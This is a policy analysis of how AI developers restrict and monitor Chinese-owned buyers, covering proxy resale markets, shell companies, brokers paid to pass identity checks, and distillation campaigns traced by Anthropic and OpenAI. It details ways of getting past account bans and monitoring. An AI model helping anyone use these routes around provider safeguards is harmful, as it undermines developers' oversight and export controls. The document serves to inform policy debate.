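Critics say that ownership is a poor guide to a buyer's intentions. An ownership test blocks a Chinese-owned hotel chain as well as a supplier to the Chinese army. When reporters asked about Anthropic's ownership rule in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to the "politicisation" of technology and trade, according to an AFP report published by RTÉ.

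Anthropic argues that the buyer's intentions don't settle the matter, because legal requirements make pressure from the state hard to resist, whatever a company's managers would prefer. This answers the point about intent well, but it leaves open how likely the state is to want anything from a hotel chain. An intelligence agency could more easily open its own account under a false name, but a large, legitimate customer would give it better cover, because a few sensitive requests would be hard to spot among thousands about room bookings.

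Others have suggested that refusing harmless buyers loses a company little business. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, told AFP in 2025 that the immediate commercial effect of Anthropic's rule might be modest, partly because Chinese groups were already choosing AI developed at home. But if few of them wanted Claude, the rule also prevented little harm. Some Chinese groups do want American models, since OpenAI and Google supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

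A seller could instead refuse only companies that it or the government has named. The usual objection is that a named company can set up a new subsidiary. Just Security cites Kharon, a risk intelligence firm, which documented Chinese technology companies creating unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being placed on a US restricted list. A list therefore needs an ownership rule, but the rule could apply only to companies that the listed ones own. The suspended BIS Affiliates Rule works this way, and would cover a new subsidiary of a listed weapons supplier but not the hotel chain.

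A supporter of the broader test has to argue that the list would miss too many dangerous companies. That is plausible for companies whose military work is secret, but less so for the best-known AI laboratories, which a seller can easily name.

### Buyers who lie

Refusing to sell to a buyer prevents harm only if the buyer doesn't get access another way. Anthropic wasn't selling to DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax when it found all three using Claude through proxy services and fraudulent accounts. The seller knows less about a buyer that gets access this way than about an honest customer, because the account name is false and the owner is hidden.

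Supporters of blocking can reply that covert access is less reliable and that a seller can sometimes identify who is behind it. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. But this is Anthropic's own account of the campaigns it caught, so it can't show how many the company missed.

The comparison with monitored sales depends on three quantities. Let M be the harm that a dangerous buyer would do as an identified and monitored customer, C the harm it would do through covert access, and r the probability that it returns covertly after a refusal. Refusal reduces the expected harm from that buyer only if

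M > r × C.

If half of the refused buyers return covertly, refusal helps as long as covert access is less than twice as harmful as a monitored account. If nearly all of them return, refusal helps only if covert access is less harmful than a monitored account, perhaps because it is slower or more expensive.

The three campaigns suggest that r is high for a laboratory determined to distill a model. An ordinary subsidiary with auditors and a reputation to protect is less likely to lie about its ownership, but also less likely to do harm. Refusing to sell does the most good when the buyer would misuse the model but wouldn't lie to get it.

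## How do refused buyers get access anyway?

A refused buyer can still get access to the model in two main ways. It can buy from a proxy service, which forwards its requests through accounts the seller has already accepted, or through an overseas company that passes the seller's checks. A proxy hides the buyer, so the seller can't apply a rule about buyers until it spots the proxy. An overseas company buys in its own name, and whether the seller accepts it depends on what the seller checks.

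### The resale trade

Chinese developers call a proxy service a "transfer station". Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the most detailed description of the trade in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May 2026. She describes a chain of small specialists, with hardly anyone running all of it. Some acquire accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and the proxy's operator sells access to customers, who pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. When Anthropic closes an operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can open within hours.

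Customers rarely know who runs these services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, 15 of them run by individuals with no transparent identity. Only one had a valid company registration in China, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. Some operators also accept cryptocurrency, which is harder to trace than other forms of payment. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that 40 of 100 proxy services accepted it, though Chainalysis has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

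Most of the buyers want the models for ordinary work. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, as well as companies that send internal work through a proxy. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 research projects that used language models through an API, drawn from two 2024 AI conferences, and found that 21 used at least one of these unofficial services. According to Anthropic, the laboratories it caught distilling Claude bought access in the same market, so their requests were mixed in with those of ordinary users.

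Nobody has a good figure for the size of the trade. Team Cymru, an internet security company, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). One relay may serve a large business or a programmer and three friends, so these figures aren't counts of businesses. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sold access to Claude. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a claim that China has tens of thousands of such resellers, but doesn't say who counted them.

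### How a tenth of the price can pay

Qian found Claude tokens on sale for as little as 10% of Anthropic's price. More typically, a proxy charges 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. A yuan is worth about 15 US cents, so the buyer saves about 85%.

Chinese developers explain the discount with the phrase "one fish, three meals". The operator gets its supply cheaply, gives customers less than they paid for, and sells records of their queries.

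Cheap supply can come from free trial credits, unused allowances, or discounts meant for universities and companies. Flat-rate subscriptions are another source, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Qian mentions a Claude plan at $200 a month that allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API. An operator can split one plan among several customers. If it charges them 15 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens at API prices, it recovers the subscription once they have used

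$200 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $1,333

worth of tokens. Everything after that is profit, minus the cost of running the service. If Anthropic closes the account before the customers reach that point, the operator loses money on it. Some operators may have almost no supply costs, because they use accounts that someone bought with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how common this is.

The operator can also make more money by sending a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and labelling the answer as the expensive model's, or by overstating how many tokens a request used.

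Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, which can record them. With coding tools, these records include real engineering problems and the steps that solved them, which a developer could use to train a model. Some Chinese developers told Qian that operators offer cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. Qian thinks prices of 10% or less depend on this income.

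That inference is weaker than it looks. An operator charging 10 cents on the dollar recovers the price of a $200 subscription after selling $2,000 worth of use. Qian doesn't say how much use a plan allows, so one subscription might allow that much, and an operator with stolen accounts could profit at almost any price. Qian also says that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell the records, although later in the same article she writes as if the sales were established. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of her research, warns that the research rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. She does point to several public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source.

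If operators do sell the records, a laboratory could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests itself. Anthropic would see only programmers' ordinary work requests, not the repetitive prompts it treats as a sign of distillation.

### What the buyer gets

Buyers of cheap access often don't get the model they asked for. Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in depth, with eight models on each. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which checks whether they match the known response patterns of the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. The researchers say their results don't extend beyond these three services, although Qian's article describes the study as an audit of 17.

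In a later test with newer models and more services, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and compared their answers to factual questions with answers from the official APIs. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is only suggestive. Different answers don't prove that a relay swapped the model, since changed settings or added instructions could have the same effect.

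The researchers also chose relays that had an English interface and took credit cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. The services most Chinese customers use could be better or worse.

Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers could check account balances at six services, and one of them charged for the extra tokens. Such charges make the advertised discount unreliable. If a relay sells input at 15% of the official price but bills a 1,000-token request as 5,200 tokens, the customer pays 78% of the official price for that input.

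Customers can't tell from the answers whether the operator keeps their data, and the tests by Wu and colleagues couldn't detect it either. China's Ministry of State Security has warned Chinese citizens that some relay platforms retained user data, and that weak security increased the risk of leaks and "illicit data trading", according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). A Chinese company that sends its source code through an anonymous proxy to save money risks having that code retained, leaked or sold.

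### Companies abroad

A Chinese company may open an office in Singapore for reasons other than evading controls. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, quotes an executive at a data company who says some of his Chinese customers' researchers can't leave China without telling the government, so the customers need staff abroad. OpenAI and Google knowingly sell to some of these companies' subsidiaries, which is legal under US rules, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*. But the Financial Times has also reported a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that serve to get round controls and acquire US technology, according to The Decoder.

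Anthropic's ownership test works well when a Chinese company wholly owns a subsidiary and the subsidiary truthfully reports its owner. It works less well if the Chinese group has cut its stake to 49%, because Anthropic then has to find out who actually controls the subsidiary. It isn't clear whether any group has done this to keep access. Public reports of evasion describe subsidiaries and shell companies, and a group that can buy cheap access through a proxy has little reason to reorganise its shareholdings.

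A new firm with the same people is harder still to block. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. According to Ang, it wanted to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny and raise money more easily, so the move wasn't a scheme to buy Claude. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion that December, but Beijing blocked the deal and in April 2026 ordered the companies to unwind it. Manus's remaining operations in China were enough for the Chinese government to claim jurisdiction. A company can therefore move its headquarters out of China and remain within Beijing's reach, which a test based on headquarters can miss. This was Anthropic's reason for having an ownership test.

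Anthropic's November 2026 policy narrows this gap by covering individual owners from unsupported regions. It would not apply to a firm that hires a refused company's engineers but has investors from elsewhere. Perhaps it shouldn't, since many such firms will be independent businesses whose staff changed jobs.

Some buyers lie about ownership. DT Next reports that resellers have set up shell companies outside China, some in the United States, and used them to get business contracts from Anthropic or AWS. Such a company passes an ownership test on paper if its registered owner is a local person who lends their name. It can then supply a proxy, so a seller that treats proxies and overseas companies as separate problems may miss the connection.

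### The spyware comparison

The Atlantic Council compares these overseas companies to those in the spyware trade. Spyware is software that secretly collects information from someone's phone or computer. In 2013 dozens of countries added it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The council's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape any one country's restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales there. Founders and staff often moved to new companies when their old ones attracted scrutiny, and investment from abroad made the real owners hard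 to trace.

The comparison is good evidence that a list of names goes out of date as soon as someone registers a new company. It also explains why a seller might want to know who runs a buyer as well as who owns it.

A refused buyer can get around a rule based on location by moving, but moving doesn't by itself get it around a rule based on ownership. A Chinese company that opens a Singapore office still needs an account with an American seller, which can apply the same ownership test there as in Shanghai and close the account if it learns something new. Spyware differs because the vendors were the ones who moved. When a vendor leaves Israel for a country with looser rules, it takes its software and engineers along, and the Israeli licensing office loses control over the new business.

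AI sellers also have a harder job because they have so many buyers to check. A licensing office can examine a spyware export in detail, while Anthropic has hundreds of thousands of business customers.

The comparison fits the proxy operators much better. They are vendors too, and they can register companies wherever the seller does business, close when they attract attention, and reopen with the same suppliers. But they don't have the model itself, so they have to keep finding new accounts. A laboratory that succeeds in distilling a model no longer needs accounts, because it can run the student model on its own machines.

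### Does a leaky rule still raise costs or limit use?

A restriction that many people get around can still do some good if it makes access more expensive or reduces use. The evidence on whether restrictions raise the cost of access is mixed.

A programmer in Shanghai can pay less for tokens than a customer in Chicago who buys from the official seller, but the restriction doesn't cause the discount, so the low price isn't evidence that the restriction has failed. Half of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested offered prices below the official ones to customers in the United States, where both models are on sale. Cheap resale would probably survive if Anthropic dropped its country rules, and some Chinese buyers would keep using it to save money.

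Buyers who want their own account pay more. Anthropic began checking some users' identity documents and faces in April 2026. Cheng reports in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* that brokers responded by paying people in Indonesia one to two dollars to register accounts and complete the checks. One online shop charged Chinese customers $180 a month for Claude's Max plan and another $20 for verification. Qian gives the price of a Max plan as $200, so the shop offered little or no discount.

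These accounts don't always last, or even work. Xiaopai Liu, who runs a small AI image company, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. Macheng Shen, an independent researcher, paid about $190 for an account and never managed to log in. Liu kept buying replacements for a while because Claude saved him enough work to make it worthwhile. By late 2026 he had added three accounts for Google's Gemini and said he might switch his spending to Gemini if he lost another Claude account. Anthropic would then lose a user in China to another American company that doesn't officially serve the mainland either.

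Anthropic's enforcement therefore seems to make access less reliable, at least for individuals. But two buyers are too few to show how common their experience is, and a reporter is more likely to hear from people whose accounts failed than from people whose accounts worked.

The restriction clearly hasn't stopped determined laboratories from using the models heavily, since the campaigns Anthropic caught ran to millions of exchanges. Other measurements show heavy traffic but not its purpose. Team Cymru watched a cluster of 304 relays in the United States receive about 14 terabytes in eight days from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong. Seventeen relays sent 58 times as much data to Anthropic's API as they received from it. Help Net Security says this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but a coding assistant that sends a large part of a project with each question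 would produce a similar imbalance. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after American companies release new models. The company suggests that buyers want the new capabilities quickly, but says its data can't confirm the cause.

None of these figures shows how much more use there would have been without the restriction. A count of Chinese companies using Claude before and after Anthropic introduced its ownership test in September 2025 would help, but Anthropic is the only company that could attempt one. Its spokesperson told WIRED that it had worked to detect and disrupt proxy networks, but didn't say how many users lost access or how many came back. Outsiders could check resale prices, which should rise if bans are making accounts scarce. Qian's token prices from the spring and Cheng's account prices from the autumn are for different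 products, so they can't show whether that has happened.

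## Why sell to Chinese-owned buyers under monitoring?

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also develop AI models, so OpenAI and Google were knowingly selling to possible competitors. Anthropic's ownership rule forbids such sales.

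The argument for selling to Chinese-owned buyers under monitoring is that a seller can watch, sue and cut off a known customer, while a buyer it refuses may go to a proxy service or a rival. Sales also bring in revenue and perhaps some leverage, and most use is probably ordinary business.

### What OpenAI and Google sold

Neither company has said much about the sales. Press accounts describe "advanced AI services" without naming the models or giving the prices or amount of use. Baidu declined to comment and Tencent didn't answer questions about how it used American models, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI、Google賣AI模型給黑名單陸企！美遏中政策爆漏洞*.

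The sales were lawful because Singapore wasn't a restricted place. US export controls apply to particular buyers and places, as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains. All three parent companies are on the Section 1260H list, but it doesn't ban such sales. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list and calls the Pentagon's decision to include it "arbitrary and capricious", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. US rules restricted direct access to a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, The Next Web reported, but they didn't stop listed companies from using advanced AI in general.

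The law on chips has since become stricter. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced rules that require exporters to get US approval before sending advanced chips to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. The rules cover chip shipments, so they don't determine whether a Singapore subsidiary may buy a model's answers.

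OpenAI defended its sales by saying that it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation in the places where it accepts Chinese-owned customers, and it gave an example. Google pointed to its ban on distillation and argued that limits based on location do little because capable attackers easily get around them. That is a fair criticism of blocking by location, but it isn't evidence that Google's own monitoring works.

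### The Alibaba suspension

In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it reported the activity to the US government. The public learned of this only in July, after the Financial Times contacted the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

OpenAI hasn't published how many exchanges these users made, how many accounts they had or when the activity began. The large numbers that often appear next to this case come from Anthropic and concern Claude, so OpenAI's could be far higher or far lower. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter dated June 10 that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between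 April 22 and June 5.

It also isn't clear whether the suspended users worked for the Singapore subsidiary that OpenAI knowingly supplied, or for another part of Alibaba that had opened accounts without disclosing that it was part of Alibaba. The suspension would be a test of monitored sales only if they worked for the subsidiary.

The missing start date matters because a distiller keeps whatever it collected before the seller noticed. Anthropic's figures come to about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, taking one extra week to react would give the distiller another 4.5 million exchanges, about a third as many as MiniMax made in its whole campaign against Claude.

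Some evidence suggests that OpenAI acted late. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. They accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The alleged distillation took place at least five months before OpenAI's suspension, so if the same users were responsible, they had plenty of time before OpenAI acted.

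But nothing public connects the two events. The traffic in late 2025 may have come through proxy services, in which case monitoring known customers would have missed it. The advisory also gives little indication of how much Alibaba used GPT. The agencies estimated that six Chinese companies had together used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

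The suspension is good evidence that OpenAI monitors at least some users with links to China and is willing to cut them off. We don't know whether it acted in time, but that doesn't mean it should have refused Alibaba from the start. Anthropic did refuse Alibaba, and says that operators linked to Alibaba still obtained 28.8 million exchanges with its models.

### What a seller can see

When a company buys under its own name, the seller can add up everything the company's employees send, compare the total with its stated business, and ask about anything odd. If the seller then reports the customer to the government, it can name the actual company.

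A seller loses most of this when the buyer uses fraudulent accounts. Dividing Anthropic's 28.8 million exchanges by 25,000 accounts gives about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Some accounts must have sent many more than the average, but a programmer could easily send 26 requests in a morning. If one customer had sent all 640,000 daily requests, the seller would have noticed the volume immediately, but would still have had to work out the reason. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a large business customer can resemble a distiller, and that a seller can mistake either for the other.

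A customer can evade monitoring by keeping two sets of accounts, doing its honest work through the official one and distilling through a proxy. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. A laboratory with those skills could use them whether or not it was also a customer. Selling to Alibaba's subsidiary therefore gives OpenAI a clear view only of the traffic that Alibaba chooses to send through official accounts.

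Ordinary work can also become training data later. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said Alibaba had used answers from Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen at customer service and at agentic work, which means carrying out a series of steps such as finding an order and issuing a refund. Suppose an online retailer's Singapore subsidiary uses GPT to answer shoppers' questions about late parcels. These are real conversations, and the company has a good reason to keep them. If its parent trains a model on them a year later, the seller can't detect the breach, because the training happens on someone else's computers. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba has been training its latest models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, so the conversations might not have to leave the region.

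This kind of leak is probably slower than a deliberate campaign. The retailer gets only the questions its shoppers ask, and few shoppers will ask for a proof or difficult code. A seller mainly worried about its model's reasoning and coding abilities might accept that risk, but it would have less reason to if it wanted to protect the model's customer service skills.

### Where refused buyers go

Refused buyers still need a model. Some use proxies, where the seller can see less of what they do, and others change supplier. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open-source systems, mostly from Meta, another American company, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). A buyer that OpenAI refused today could choose from several good Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has even been winning users in the United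 States, Broadband Breakfast reports.

To a supporter of monitored sales, this means that refusing a buyer can leave everyone knowing less about how it uses AI. The buyer can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, where nobody monitors what it does. If that model is capable enough for a harmful project, OpenAI's refusal doesn't prevent the project, and OpenAI loses the chance to detect it.

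Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws the opposite conclusion. According to The Next Web, he argues that export controls are the best tool for slowing China's AI progress and that Chinese companies shouldn't have the most advanced American models, wherever they log in from. On his view, a buyer ending up with a weaker model is a good result.

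Much of this disagreement depends on how much better the American model is than the buyer's alternative. If the difference is small, refusing the sale achieves little and making it gives little away. A large difference means that refusal deprives the buyer of something valuable, but also gives the buyer a stronger reason to find a proxy. McGuire's position is therefore most convincing for the newest models, provided that sellers can keep refused buyers from getting them covertly.

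### Revenue and leverage

Sales to Chinese-owned companies help American developers pay for their next models. They may also give the seller some influence over the customer, because a company that has built its software around GPT would suffer if OpenAI cut it off.

How much influence depends on what the customer would gain by breaking the rules. Let G be that gain, L the loss if the seller ends its access, and p the probability that the seller catches it. The threat of suspension deters a customer that thinks only about its own profit if

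p × L > G.

A Chinese-owned hotel chain has no model to train, so its G is close to zero, and even a small chance of losing its booking assistant is enough to deter it from cheating. Alibaba's G could be large, since better training data would improve Qwen. Its L is probably modest, because its programmers can switch to Qwen if they lose GPT. The seller therefore has the least leverage over buyers like Alibaba, which it has the most reason to worry about.

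L is smaller still when the customer has a second American supplier, because a customer banned by one seller can send the same requests to the other. In July, a month after OpenAI's suspension, the Financial Times named both Google and OpenAI as suppliers of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The three US agencies want sellers to share intelligence about distillation, which would help, but SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do this.

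Chinese policy works against the hope that sales will make Chinese business depend on American models and so give the United States as a whole some leverage. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China is itself cracking down on the use of Western models. Chinese companies also remember that OpenAI blocked them in 2024, so a prudent one would keep an alternative ready. And a seller that carries out a threat to cut off a customer loses its influence over that customer, who no longer has any access to protect.

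### Ordinary business and military use

Chinese-owned companies probably use American models mostly for ordinary purposes. Many have real operations in Singapore, where Tencent, for example, has deepened its investment, according to Ang. Qian's research found that most buyers in the proxy trade wanted the models for everyday work. But neither OpenAI nor Google has published what its Chinese-owned customers use its models for, so this is an inference from what such companies generally do.

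Even if most Chinese-owned customers would use a model harmlessly, it matters which companies they are. Suppose a seller has 1,000 such customers and ten of them would misuse its model. Refusing them all turns away 990 harmless businesses, but this may still be justified if one of the ten is a large AI laboratory that could do more damage than the other nine together. Ordinary use is therefore a strong reason to sell to hotels and shipping firms, but a weaker reason to sell to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which own AI laboratories as well as ordinary businesses.

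Critics worry even more about military work that looks like ordinary business. A US government memo alleged that Alibaba had enabled Chinese military cyber activity and provided access to data, according to Firstpost's *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges*. If that is true, when a subsidiary asks for help merging two databases of names and addresses, the result could be for a delivery service or an intelligence file, and the seller would see the same request either way.

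Supporters can reply that an army doesn't need a subsidiary's account to get a model. This is their better reply, though it only shows that refusing to sell may not work. They can also say that a seller that knows who a customer is can limit the service it provides, for example by refusing to help with cyber operations. That is useful for obviously dangerous requests, but it doesn't help with the databases. The Alibaba suspension concerned distillation, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would notice military use by a subsidiary.

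### A seller that polices its own customers

A seller that charges by the token earns more from customers who use more. Distillation takes a lot of tokens, so a distiller may be one of the seller's best customers until the seller acts against it. The seller also decides what counts as suspicious, how long to investigate and whether to tell anyone.

The seller's conflict of interest is less serious for distillation than for military use, so its monitoring deserves more trust on distillation. If Alibaba copies GPT's abilities into Qwen, OpenAI loses future sales to Qwen, so it has its own commercial reason to stop the copying. The harm from military use falls on other people. A seller that overlooked a suspicious customer would keep the revenue and might never hear about the consequences.

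OpenAI's handling of the Alibaba case fits this picture only in part. It gave up revenue and told the government within the month, which a company that cared only about sales wouldn't have done. But it told the public only after a newspaper asked. In September, by contrast, it openly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI may be more discreet about customers than about competitors, but two cases aren't enough to tell. It may also have had better evidence against Moonshot, or have felt freer to speak once the US agencies had accused Moonshot.

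### Suing a subsidiary

Some American companies would rather address distillation through contracts and narrow laws than through broad bans. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting this approach in July 2026, and Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it, according to Caixin Global (2026). These companies have a stake in this. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, and Meta used distillation to train its Muse Glimmer model.

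Contracts are useful only if the seller can enforce them. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American AI companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The missing definition is a serious obstacle to a claim of theft but less of one to a claim for breach of contract, because the seller can define distillation in the terms the customer agrees to.

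Even a well-drafted contract could be hard to enforce. The Singapore subsidiary signs it, but the parent in Hangzhou may train the new model. A court would normally treat them as separate companies, so the seller might win damages from a subsidiary with few assets and get nothing from the parent. The seller would also have to prove that the new model had learned from its own model's answers, and calculate its loss. If it wanted the parent to delete the new model, it would probably need the help of a Chinese court. The seller could make it easier to hold the parent liable by requiring it to sign as well, which a parent with honest intentions might accept.

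Having the customer in Singapore helps a little. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in November 2026 that the country investigates breaches of its own laws and doesn't condone companies using their links with it to break other countries' laws. But distillation that only breaks a seller's terms may not break Singapore's laws or any other country's.

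Official investigations are also slow. In February 2025, Singapore began investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company, over suspected false declarations about computer servers. Singapore was still investigating 21 months later, and Teo said that Supermicro, the American server maker, had given the authorities very little information. OpenAI can suspend an account the same day, but if it had to wait 21 months for a remedy against a distiller, it would probably have already replaced the copied model.

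## What distillation has monitoring caught?

Anthropic's monitoring has caught some very large distillation campaigns, and the company has named the Chinese developers it holds responsible, but it has been less successful at keeping them out. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, lists all three again, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

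Other American sellers have reported the same problem. In February, months before it acted against Alibaba and Moonshot, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also blamed other Chinese firms. Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker of distillation threats in 2026. The table relies on Anthropic's figures, which are the most detailed released but are all the company's own measurements.

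### The campaigns

| Reported | Company | Period counted | Accounts | Exchanges | Target | How Anthropic traced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DeepSeek | not given | not given separately | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | matching traffic, shared payment methods, timing, request metadata |
| February | Moonshot | not given | hundreds | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
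| February | MiniMax | not given | not given separately | over 13 million | coding and tool use | metadata, infrastructure, timing against its product plans |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | software engineering, multi-step tasks | not given in press accounts of the letter |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million | reasoning traces of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | one fixed prompt across the accounts |
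| September | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one proxy network | over 23 million | reasoning traces | not explained |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | not given | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces of Opus | not explained |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces of Opus 4.8, grading, cyber skills | not explained |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | coding sessions to use as training data | not explained |

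The three February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Anthropic's September report gives no counts for SenseTime or for MiniMax's later activity.

The five September figures total about 190 million exchanges, but they cover very different lengths of time, so they are a poor guide to who used Claude most heavily. DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, or about 860,000 a day. Moonshot had nearly twice as many, but over three months, which is 250,000 a day.

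Any total for the year also depends on which disclosures it includes. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the Washington think tank SCSP put online in October, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. It uses only the February and June figures, which leaves out most of the exchanges Anthropic has reported.

### Alibaba's two totals

Anthropic sent its June letter about Alibaba to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It also told White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The letter covers April 22 to June 5 and the September report covers May to July, so they overlap from May 1 to June 5.

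Anthropic doesn't say whether its September count of 151 million exchanges includes those it reported in June. If both counts are accurate, the total is between 151 million and about 180 million, the higher figure assuming no overlap.

A rough estimate is possible if the June exchanges arrived at a steady rate. Nine of the 45 days fell in April, so about 5.8 million exchanges came before the September period began and 23 million came during it. If Anthropic included those 23 million in its September count, the combined total is about 157 million. The rest of the September count then falls between June 6 and July 31:

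(151 million − 23 million) ÷ 56 days ≈ 2.3 million a day.

That is about three and a half times the rate in the June letter, and it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If this reading is right, Alibaba's use of Claude grew sharply after Anthropic found the campaign and wrote to the Senate about it.

Anthropic may instead have rechecked its records for May and attributed more of the traffic to Alibaba. In that case the campaign grew less, but the June count missed much of it. The published figures fit either explanation, and both reflect poorly on the monitoring.

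The account numbers are even harder to compare. Anthropic reported almost 25,000 accounts in June. In September it described two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts, and said that more than 3,500 accounts were sending requests at the campaign's peak. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, attributes all 151 million exchanges to those 3,500 accounts, but Anthropic gave that figure only for the peak. The average account sent about 860 requests on the busiest day, compared with about 26 a day in June, so either Alibaba had begun to use each account much more heavily or Anthropic was counting accounts differently.

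### How Anthropic traces a campaign

To identify a campaign, Anthropic first has to link accounts held under different names. In its February case against DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts so that it runs faster and attracts less attention.

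Shared payment cards are weaker evidence when a laboratory buys through a proxy service, because the operator may use the same few cards for many unrelated customers. Anthropic can then trace the cards to the operator, but still has to work out which customer sent each request.

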